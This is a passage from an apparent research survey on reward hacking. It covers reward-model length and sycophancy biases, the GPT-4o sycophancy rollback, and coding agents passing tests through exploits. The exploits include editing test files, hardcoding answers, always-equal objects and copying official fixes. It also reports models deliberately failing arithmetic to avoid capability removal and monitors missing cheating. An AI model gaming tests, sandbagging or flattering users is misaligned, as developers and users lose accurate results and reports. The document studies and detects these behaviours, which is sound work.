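They recommend this comparison as a routine check before training. Its predictions were right in all nine experiments where they applied it, though they made two of those predictions after training. The check requires someone to know which failure to label. It also works only for exploits that the initial policy produces often enough to measure.

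When Robometer failed the check, Luo and colleagues reset every object not named in the instruction to its starting position in the simulator, then rendered the frames again and rescored them with Robometer. Training on these scores raised success on the first drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points.

In two CHERRL runs, with planted tone on VerInstruct and planted layout on HealthBench, the model did not learn to exploit the planted feature. Both features earned the same half-point bonus as the features that spread, so a good answer with either one would have outscored every honest answer. Wang and colleagues think the model rarely produced these features on those tasks and might have learned to exploit them with more training, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the score advantage was large, but too few samples had the feature for training to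 reinforce it. By contrast, the wrong-drawer exploit scored slightly below success on average, but it was already common, and training nearly doubled its frequency.

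## Measurements of length, sycophancy and style bias

Reward models also learn biases that no experimenter planted, because the people who label comparisons have their own preferences. Two 2023 papers documented the best-known cases. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* that preference training raised reward largely by making answers longer, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even when the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

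### Which answers gain from length

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on human comparisons of chatbot answers. Labellers had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with them on 80.7% of those pairs, but on only 56.9% of the pairs where they had preferred the shorter answer. It therefore chose the longer answer in roughly 65% of all pairs, about seven points more often than the labellers did. A second reward model, built on Gemma2-9B, agreed with the labellers on 47.6% of the pairs where they had preferred the shorter answer, which is worse than chance.

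This test shows that the reward models rely on length, but it doesn't measure how much of that reliance is unjustified, because any imperfect predictor uses features that usually accompany the preferred answer. Ranking by length alone would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. The predicted reward rises almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases falls slightly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had worried that a reward model might keep rewarding length after extra text stopped helping. This curve shows no sign of that, but it covers ordinary answers, not the extreme lengths that training might reach. Some of the initial rise may be justified, since very short answers are often unhelpful.

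Their debiasing method, FiMi-RM, alternates between fitting this curve and training the reward model to fit the human comparisons while being uncorrelated with the curve. The table compares the two reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B.

| | Ordinary reward model | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the preferred answer is longer | 80.7% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy when the preferred answer is shorter | 56.9% | 65.7% |
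| Overall accuracy | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| Average length under best-of-8 (tokens) | 148 | 125 |
| Average length after DPO (tokens) | 254 | 174 |
| Win rate under best-of-8, adjusted for length | 68.3% | 72.6% |
| Win rate after DPO, adjusted for length | 58.6% | 62.2% |

The win rates come from GPT-4's comparisons with the starting model's answers. Even the biased reward model led to better answers than the starting model's, which fits the theory that a modest bonus leaves the highest-scoring answers among the best. The debiased reward model chose the longer answer in about 57% of pairs, close to the labellers' rate, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. The results have no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be chance.

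DPO with the ordinary reward model produced answers averaging 254 tokens, well into the range where that reward model no longer gave longer answers higher scores. The reward model only relabelled 8,000 existing pairs and never scored the trained model's own answers, so training could extend the preference for length beyond the range where the reward model showed it. DPO may also add length by itself, since it also produced longer answers than best-of-8 when both used the debiased reward model.

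Zhao and colleagues compare the lengths of the answers that different reward models select, but they don't compare high-scoring answers with those in the middle of the ranking. Lamparth and colleagues provide a rough substitute for that comparison. They generated 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and calculated the correlation between length and score for each prompt. For five reward models, the average correlations ranged from −0.06 to +0.17.

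Correlations this small are hard for an expert to notice by reading individual answers. If length and score were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.13, the winner of best-of-64 would be longer than the average answer about 62% of the time, versus 50% for a random answer.

### Corrections that pass their own test

The same experiment tested two ways of removing length bias from a trained reward model. Post-hoc calibration, from Zeyu Huang and colleagues, fits a curve of score against length over many prompts and subtracts that curve from the scores. A linear probe, from Fein and colleagues, finds a direction in the reward model's activations that distinguishes long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes that direction.

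Calibration reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled, but within prompts, where best-of-N selection happens, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. In the table, a win rate of 50% means that, after adjusting for length, the corrected reward model's choices were no better or worse than the original's.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
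|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibrating a reward model for length can create a bias. Suppose the model scores essays above factual answers for reasons unrelated to length, and essays are longer. The pooled curve then rises with length, so the correction subtracts more from longer texts, and the calibrated model favours shorter answers to a single essay question. On the maths problems in GSM8K, the calibrated reward models all favoured longer answers. This may be because harder problems have longer solutions with lower scores, which would make the pooled curve fall with length.

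Both corrections lowered the win rate of RM-RB2, the only reward model that slightly favoured shorter answers before correction. Calibration also cut its best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%. Lamparth and colleagues didn't tune the calibration strength for each reward model, so a weaker or stronger setting might have done better. A developer who checked only the pooled correlation would have approved all of these corrections.

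### Agreement with a mistaken user

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory of sycophancy on factual questions that hinted at the user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

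Answers that agreed with the user had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

If agreement had no effect on a reward model's scores, agreeing answers would score higher on about half the prompts by chance, so these reward models scored correction higher on most prompts. The figure also counts prompts without measuring the size of the score gap. With 64 answers in each group, chance would typically shift the difference in means by about 0.18 standard deviations, so some prompts with small gaps may be counted as favouring the wrong kind of answer.

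The groups also differed in ways other than agreement. An instruction to support the user probably makes the answer more encouraging and less hedged, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or tone. Agreement wasn't always a mistake either, because in one prompt template the user suggests the correct answer, and one question asks for the model's favourite colour.

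The split still predicted how selection would affect a different model's answers. As N grew, best-of-N chose sycophantic answers more often on prompts where agreement had the higher mean reward, and less often on the others. A larger N draws winners from higher ranks, so agreeing answers must have been overrepresented near the top on the first group of prompts and underrepresented there on the second. Averaging over all the prompts could have hidden both effects. Shapira and colleagues don't report the share of agreeing answers at each score rank, so the pattern in the middle ranks is unknown.

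They also compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the trained version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This seems at odds with the other results, because if correction earns more reward on most prompts, training might be expected to reduce sycophancy overall. The rise could come from large effects on a minority of prompts, or from differences between the reward used in that training and the three they measured.

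### Formatting and confident tone

Instructing a model to agree changes several features of its answers at once, whereas rewriting an existing answer can change one feature and almost nothing else. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit that used rewriting to test Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models in the table above. The auditors added one attribute at a time without changing the length, then scored both versions with the reward model and with a strong language model as judge. The reward model gave higher scores for 10 of 17 candidate attributes that lowered the judge's score. These included triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official and made-up supporting details.

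This measures how much an attribute adds to the score, but not where answers with that attribute fall in the score distribution, which also depends on how common they are. Ordinary answers almost never have triple spaces, so a large enough bonus for them would produce a few outliers at the top. Models invent supporting details much more often, so a bonus for those could raise scores throughout the range. The auditors also caution that a trained model won't necessarily learn to exploit a bias they find in its reward model.

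Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models treat stated confidence as a sign of quality and give lower scores to correct answers that hedge. Training doesn't always amplify this preference, since stated confidence didn't rise when they trained a model with the audited Skywork reward model without a length penalty.

### When removing one bias changes another

In the experiment mentioned in the theory of shifted distributions, stated confidence rose when a length penalty was added. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four models trained at each setting.

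| | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended factual accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which suppressing one bias shifts optimization to a correlated one. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that the reward model already gives confident answers higher scores.

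Under the covariance rule, which assumes that rewards are linear and answer features are jointly normal, a penalty of c per unit of length changes the average of any other feature by −k × c × its covariance with length. Features that usually accompany short answers therefore become more common. The harm from the penalty depends on the model being trained, because longer answers may be better in one model's outputs and worse in another's.

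The experiment is weaker evidence for this particular substitution. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of the increase and higher confidence for only 4. The penalty may have removed text that helped the model answer correctly. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model gave the trained model's answers higher scores for expressing confidence. They report only averages, so we can't tell whether the most confident answers had the highest scores. The milder penalty's effects on confidence and accuracy may also have been due to chance.

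Their stronger result is a theorem about testing. They construct four starting models for which the same correction to the same reward model has four different effects:

- Quality improves and the other bias doesn't change.
- Quality improves and the other bias changes.
- Quality declines and the other bias changes.
- Quality declines and the other bias doesn't change.

Every score calculated on a fixed test set is identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. A developer therefore has to examine answers from the optimized model, or at least reweight samples from the starting model to imitate it. The definition of substitution is broad, however, because it counts any change in the other bias, and that bias becomes weaker in the constructed example of harmful substitution.

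They also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing reward-model bias, and none had enough reported results to rule out substitution. Twelve evaluations showed that quality improved after optimization but didn't track the other biases that might have changed. FiMi-RM's evaluation has the same gap, since it covers length, win rates and two general benchmarks, but not confidence or agreement.

Other methods try to reduce biases without naming each one. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide a reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculate the reward from only one. The other part is meant to hold irrelevant features such as length, and training pushes information that predicts human preferences out of it. They report that the reward model is less sensitive to length and sycophancy and that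 models trained with it perform better.

Length and agreement do predict human preferences, so the objective favours keeping them in the part that sets the reward. Only the limit on how much information that part can hold works against this. If labellers themselves favour agreement, it can't be identified as irrelevant from their choices alone.

### When longer answers are better

These methods may remove some things worth keeping. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often prefer detailed answers for good reasons, and that users sometimes ask for them. A length bonus is unjustified only to the extent that it exceeds the value of the extra text, and that value varies between prompts.

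Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Telling someone they were wrong apparently takes more explanation, so a length penalty here could favour sycophancy. In a separate test where the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict, there was no reliable link with length.

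The penalized models in the training experiment didn't become clearly more sycophantic. Models trained without a penalty abandoned 58% of their correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", compared with 65% for those trained with the milder penalty and 60% for those trained with the stronger one. These differences could be due to chance.

The DeBERTa reward model gave the opposite result on maths problems. Its scores had a correlation of 0.30 with length on GSM8K, and removing that correlation with the linear probe raised best-of-64 accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%. A single correction for all prompts will therefore be too strong for some and too weak for others. Zhao and colleagues mention one method, ALBM, that adjusts the correction for each prompt.

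### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledges that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

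The updated model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the other results. None of the company's pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this problem because they relied on users' reactions, which training had just begun to reward more heavily. If people like being agreed with, a more sycophantic model will do better on such a test. The testers who felt uneasy were responding to a general change in tone, which is hard to show in a single conversation because one warm reply is usually unobjectionable.

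Counting how often each version endorsed a false claim would have been more informative. OpenAI has not published the reward scores, so outsiders can't check whether the most sycophantic answers also scored highest. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

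## Evidence from coding and agent tasks scored by tests

Most coding tasks use pass/fail tests for scoring, and so do many tasks for agents, which are models that work in many steps by running commands and editing files. Under these tests, a successful exploit gets the same score as honest work.

Exploits of tests take four common forms:

- The program recognises the visible tests and returns the expected outputs without computing them. Programmers call this special-casing or hardcoding.
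- The agent alters the check, for example by editing the test file.
- The agent finds the answer somewhere it wasn't meant to look, such as the version history of a software project, and copies it.
- The output satisfies a weak test without solving the task. In an early case that Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, recount, an automatic programming system had to sort a list and returned an empty one, because the test only checked that the output was in order.

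Moya and colleagues proved that you can't tell from a record of passes and failures which passes are exploits, so researchers who want to count exploits need other information about correctness.

### Tasks with no honest way to pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes honest success impossible by using a language model to rewrite the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. Any solution that passes therefore violates the specification. In the "one-off" version, one expected output is wrong, and in the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input. Agents were instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

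GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one run, GPT-5 wrapped an error code in an object that counted as equal to any string, so it matched two different strings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once added a counter that made a function return a different answer on its second call.

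These rates depend heavily on the instructions. GPT-5 passed as many as 92% of the conflicting contest problems with looser instructions and 1% with the strictest. Its rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% when agents were allowed to flag a faulty task and quit. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks.

Gabor and colleagues argue that many of these passes came from correcting a wrong test, which a user might want even though the instructions forbade it. That objection is fair for edited tests, but it is much harder to defend passing a test with an object that equals every string.

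### Held-out tests, file checks and model judges

Most problems in EvilGenie have honest solutions. The benchmark gives agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and test files they can read and edit. It holds back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agent. It also checks for changes to the test files and uses language models to judge the submitted program. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

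Gabor and colleagues tested three commercial coding agents this way: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Code used the most shortcuts on the 145 problems with unambiguous tests. Most were "heuristic" solutions, such as always returning 0 for large inputs, which handle many of the test cases but don't solve the general problem.

| Claude Code's submissions | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests only | Failed visible tests |
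|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempts | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Hardcoded answers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heuristic solutions | 3 | 3 | 24 |

Of the 33 shortcuts, 26 failed the visible tests and so earned no reward. The other seven were a tenth of the 70 submissions that passed. An audit of only the passing programs would therefore find the shortcuts that earned reward but greatly underestimate how often the agent tried one.

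The held-out tests caught four of those seven, missed three heuristic solutions, and rejected two legitimate attempts. Across all 154 problems and three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Human reviewers classified seven as reward hacks, three as heuristics and four as honest mistakes, such as a slow algorithm or a missed edge case.

The file check was even less useful for finding unearned passes. Only Gemini CLI altered or deleted test files, and its submitted program was correct every time. In most of these cases, it had deleted a test file after passing. Gabor and colleagues still count its one edit to the test script as a reward hack because the agent had also removed the time limit.

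The model judges agreed most closely with the human reviewers. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors over the Codex and Claude Code submissions, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On the nine ambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks. But the 308 submissions included only 12 confirmed hacks. People didn't review every program that all the automatic methods had accepted, so a shortcut that none of them detected might not appear in these figures.

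Judges also do worse on larger projects. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to monitor runs that had passed impossible tasks, the monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In some of the runs they missed, the agent had said its code was needed for "backward compatibility".

### Deliberate exploits and weak verifiers

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI audited 3,810 passing runs from five agent benchmarks for *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They call a pass unearned if the agent didn't show the ability the task was meant to test. They classify an unearned pass as a deliberate violation only with evidence of a specific way around the task, a knowing choice to use it, and a connection to the grade.

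In one violation, the agent downloaded the original version of the test file it was supposed to write. In another, the prompt had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, and the agent invented a constant that produced an answer beginning with them. A third agent wrote seven working tests but put them in the wrong file. It showed no sign of cheating, but its pass was unearned because the verifier had failed to enforce a requirement.

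The next table shows results on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. The Claude models attempted a different sample of tasks from the OpenAI models.

| Model | Tasks | Passed | Deliberate violations | Other unearned passes | Legitimate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |
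| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |

GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both have perfect scores, but 30% of GPT-5.1 Codex's passes were unearned, compared with 70% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude Fable 5.1 has far fewer passes than its predecessor but far more legitimate ones. These counts shouldn't be read as measures of ability, because a model that copied a fix might also have been able to write one.

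Most of the violations came from reading the official fix in the project's version history. Access to that history and to the internet varied between the sets of runs, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the recent declines to better-behaved models.

The labels also involve some judgement. Language models assigned them, treating every pass as legitimate unless they found evidence otherwise. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 of them, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated labels matched the researchers' labels on all 31 runs where the two fully agreed, but this comparison excludes the disputed cases.

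Violations and other unearned passes get the same score, but the distinction matters for repairs, since a misplaced file calls for a stricter test and a copied fix calls for blocking access to the answer. The first section's guess that adversarial exploits would tie with honest successes holds here, but passes with no sign of bad intent tie with them too. The tie therefore comes from the pass/fail scoring and is not specific to the adversarial effect.

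### Lists of labels instead of rules

A weak verifier can reverse the ranking of models. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The standard verifier applies the proposed rule to the same trains and checks the labels. A model can therefore pass without finding a rule by writing "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound" and so on.

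To catch this, the researchers renamed every train and car and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still passes the second check, but a list of names fails. The results below are for the 250 tasks in the hardest tier.

| Model | Passed with a real rule | Passed only before renaming | Total under the standard verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
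| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

The standard verifier gives the worst reasoner the highest score. Some answers also made the list look like a rule by saying that a train is eastbound if it contains one of several named cars.

Helff and colleagues say that only models trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards produce these shortcuts. They found none in the models they classed as trained without it, but they also found none in two of the three OLMo models trained with it, so such training doesn't always lead to shortcuts. They also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

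Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the standard verifier and the other by the renaming check. In the first copy, the standard score and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The standard score then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

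### From 1% of the examples to 96% of the answers

A model can also learn exploits before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. The researchers can check the arithmetic separately, so they know the true reward exactly.

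The researchers first collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, and kept those that passed the test. This common practice can't remove exploits that also pass. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 examples were exploits. Reading 100 randomly chosen examples would have had a 70% chance of finding at least one exploit, while sorting the examples by score would not have helped find any.

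The researchers then trained other models on these examples and afterwards with reinforcement learning on the test result. Reinforcement learning alone had not taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to exploit the test. Its exploit rate was still close to zero after it was trained on the examples, but reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 96%. When the researchers removed the exploits from the examples before training, the rate stayed near zero throughout and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

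Llama-3.1-8B never learned to exploit the test, even after training on the examples. Two of the eight models that started reinforcement learning without any examples still learned to exploit it.

In theory, optimal training under a KL penalty leaves the hacked share on each prompt unchanged, so it couldn't have produced an increase this large on problems the model could already solve. The result may differ from the theory because the same exploit works on every problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the checking function with one that returned "true", whereas each honest solution needs its own arithmetic. Reinforcing the exploit on one problem would then make it more likely on all the others.

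The hacking also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a model judge marked as hacks rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. Most of these hacks hardcoded test answers, so the model had learned more than one trick. Khalifa and colleagues found moderate to substantial agreement between the judge and human labels.

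### Three estimates for one model

If exploits score the same as honest successes, any measure of ability based on passes depends on how evaluators count the exploits. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

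| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* describes two of the exploits. Sol sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

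Suppose, for example, that a model attempts a long task ten times, with two honest passes, three honest failures and five exploits. Its success rate is 20% if exploits count as failures, 40% if the evaluator excludes them and 70% if they count as successes. Only the last treatment puts the task within the model's 50% horizon. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so few tasks determine the result at this length.

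None of the three ways to score an exploit is neutral. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Leaving it out assumes the model would have done as well as in its other attempts at similar tasks, which is optimistic if it cheats mainly when stuck. Counting it as a success measures the ability to pass by any means. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks.

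### When a pass is itself suspicious

All passes get the same score, but for a given exploit rate, a pass is more likely to be hacked if the model rarely solves the task honestly. If a model passes a task honestly with probability h and by an exploit with probability e, the share of passes that are hacked is e / (h + e). If e is 2%, that share is 2.4% on a task the model solves honestly 80% of the time, 50% on one it solves honestly 2% of the time, and 100% on an impossible one.

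GPT-5 nano's results on the train puzzles fit this pattern. The share of its passes that failed after renaming was zero in the easiest tier, then 17%, 83% and 96% in successively harder tiers. The exploit rate rose too, so the share grew for both reasons.

Luo and colleagues found a similar result in their audit for a single task, which required reconstructing a description of an industrial robot. Three models had passed by finding the description online. After the researchers blocked internet access, each model made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. Because honest success was so rare, the original passes deserved a closer look even before anyone read the runs.

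Zhong and colleagues found the opposite relationship with difficulty, with agents cheating more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible. On an impossible task, h is zero whatever the original difficulty, and a more complicated project may make cheating harder. On the train puzzles, harder tasks make the rule harder to find without making the labels harder to list.

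A surprising pass is a useful warning of an exploit, but unsurprising passes can be exploits too. GPT-5.1 Codex passed 73 of the 104 SWE-Bench Pro tasks legitimately, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 71 of the same 104. At least 40 tasks must be in both groups, and a pass by Sol on those would not have been surprising because an older model had already passed them legitimately.

Developers could also mix a few impossible tasks into a test set and treat any pass on them as an exploit. A pass would show that a model cheats under those conditions, but the rate might not apply to other tasks. GPT-5 cheated on almost none of the impossible contest problems when it had a full set of tools. In EvilGenie, it hardcoded answers to 0.7% of the ordinary problems and to four of the nine ambiguous ones, where the tests often accept only one of several correct answers. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models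 may be more likely to hardcode an answer that is also correct than one that is plainly wrong.

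## Developers' reports, incidents and systems that target the scorer

Under adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own goals influences the score, so where an exploit appears in the score distribution depends on those goals as well as on the scorer. Suppose an agent can fake work to get any score s from 0 to 1, and a reviewer catches the fake with probability s², because impressive work attracts more attention. An agent that ignores the reviewer fakes a score of 1. An agent that only needs to reach the pass mark of 0.5 fakes that score, and the reviewer catches it 25% of the time. If a caught fake earns nothing, an agent that wants the highest expected score maximizes s(1 − s²) and chooses about 0.58.

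There is good evidence of people stopping at the pass mark, and the coding exploits in the previous section earned only a pass. The idea that an agent would fake a middling score to avoid attention is still mostly conjecture. The nearest evidence comes from staged tests in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2024). Several models deliberately gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. Those models lowered scores they could have earned honestly, rather than cheating to raise them.

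### High scores that also serve the agent

Manheim and Garrabrant model an agent that acts before the regulator does. The regulator's metric is G + X, where G is its goal and X is an unrelated quantity. The agent has its own goal, A, and favours cases in which A × X is high. If X averages zero, this doesn't raise A on average, because A and X can both be negative. But the regulator then keeps the high-scoring cases, where X tends to be positive, so A tends to be positive too.

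In a small made-up version, G, X and A are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent keeps only the cases where A × X = 1. The average of A is still zero. If the regulator accepts every score of at least 0, the average of A rises to 1/3. If it accepts only the top score of 2, A is always 1.

Every top-scoring case now serves the agent, but G is also 1 in all of them, so an expert who checked their quality would find nothing wrong. If X is normally distributed, the agent also does some damage by favouring cases where X is far from zero, which makes the metric noisier.

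### Exam scores just above the pass mark

New York's high-school exit exams, the Regents, are scored from 0 to 100. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school usually marked them. Students needed at least 65 in five core subjects for a Regents diploma, or 55 for a lower diploma that the state was phasing out. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) examined about 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010.

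The scores followed a smooth curve except around the pass marks of 55 and 65, where too few exams scored just below the mark and too many scored at or just above it. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores farther away, then averaged the shortfall below each pass mark and the excess at or above it. Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 exams at each score from 60 to 65, but there are only 600 at each score from 60 to 64 and 3,000 at 65. About 2,000 exams have moved up, so two-thirds of the 65s are inflated, although the counts don't show which ones.

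Dee and colleagues use this method to estimate that teachers inflated 43.9% of the scores in the range where a small change could turn a fail into a pass. The inflated scores made up about 6% of all core exams. Inflation fell by about 80% in 2011, when the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring exams just below the pass mark. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking. The timing makes an innocent explanation for the spikes unlikely.

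Teachers seem to have added roughly the minimum needed to pass. In maths and science, they could usually bring a score to exactly 55 or 65. In English and social studies, one more point on an essay typically added four points to the final score, so a 63 became a 67. The inflated exams therefore had middling scores, like those of students who had passed honestly, and an inspector who read only the highest-scoring exams would have missed them.

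The method wouldn't detect a teacher who added three points to every exam, because the curve would stay smooth. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this kind of bias from real ability.

School accountability rules and performance pay didn't explain the pattern. Dee and colleagues think that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. An "adversarial" agent can therefore mean well but have different aims from the regulator's. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10, apparently because some students moved on without learning the basics.

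A developer could look for a similar spike when a graded score decides whether an agent passes, but it would be weaker evidence. Regents students couldn't see how their answers would convert into a final score, so they couldn't aim for exactly 65. An agent that can run the tests itself may also produce a spike honestly, by working until it passes and then stopping.

### High reward for little work

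Developers can also read what an agent did, which exam scores alone don't reveal. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes audits of complete runs by Occamy-1.0, a model for long office tasks. Automatic detectors first look for signs of manipulation, including an unusually high reward for little work. Each run is then reviewed in the context of its task, and any suspected exploit gets a second, independent review. Finally, the team checks the most serious judgements against the raw record of the agent's actions.

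The latest audit confirmed four exploits in 4,352 runs, all on the same task. The team counts a case only if it can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and classifies cases with missing evidence as unknown. The 0.09% rate is therefore better read as a minimum.

Comparing reward with effort can expose an exploit that has the same score as honest work. But when exploits are this rare, most warnings will be false. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, it would flag about 43 of them alongside at most four exploits. Some of those honest runs would be flagged because they were efficient, which is why the later reviews are necessary.

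The Accio Team concludes that the exploits came mainly from faulty tasks and not from strategic deception by the model. The exploits were concentrated in one task, which fits that explanation but is weak evidence against deception, since a deceptive model would also cheat where a task allowed it.

The team also warns that choosing training tasks by pass rate can favour exploits. Suppose a task is impossible with the tools provided, but one of 16 attempts passes by bypassing them. The pass rate makes the task look difficult but solvable, so a developer may select it for training, which then reinforces the exploit. Similarly, in the *Countdown-Code* experiment, keeping only passing examples preserved the exploits among them.

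### Reviewing the passes

For software tasks, the Reflection Team (2026) used a separate model to examine the code and tests behind each passing submission for signs of reward hacking, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Confirmed hacks received zero reward. The team also looked for suspicious passes across groups of attempts, and investigated groups with no passes in case the task itself was broken.

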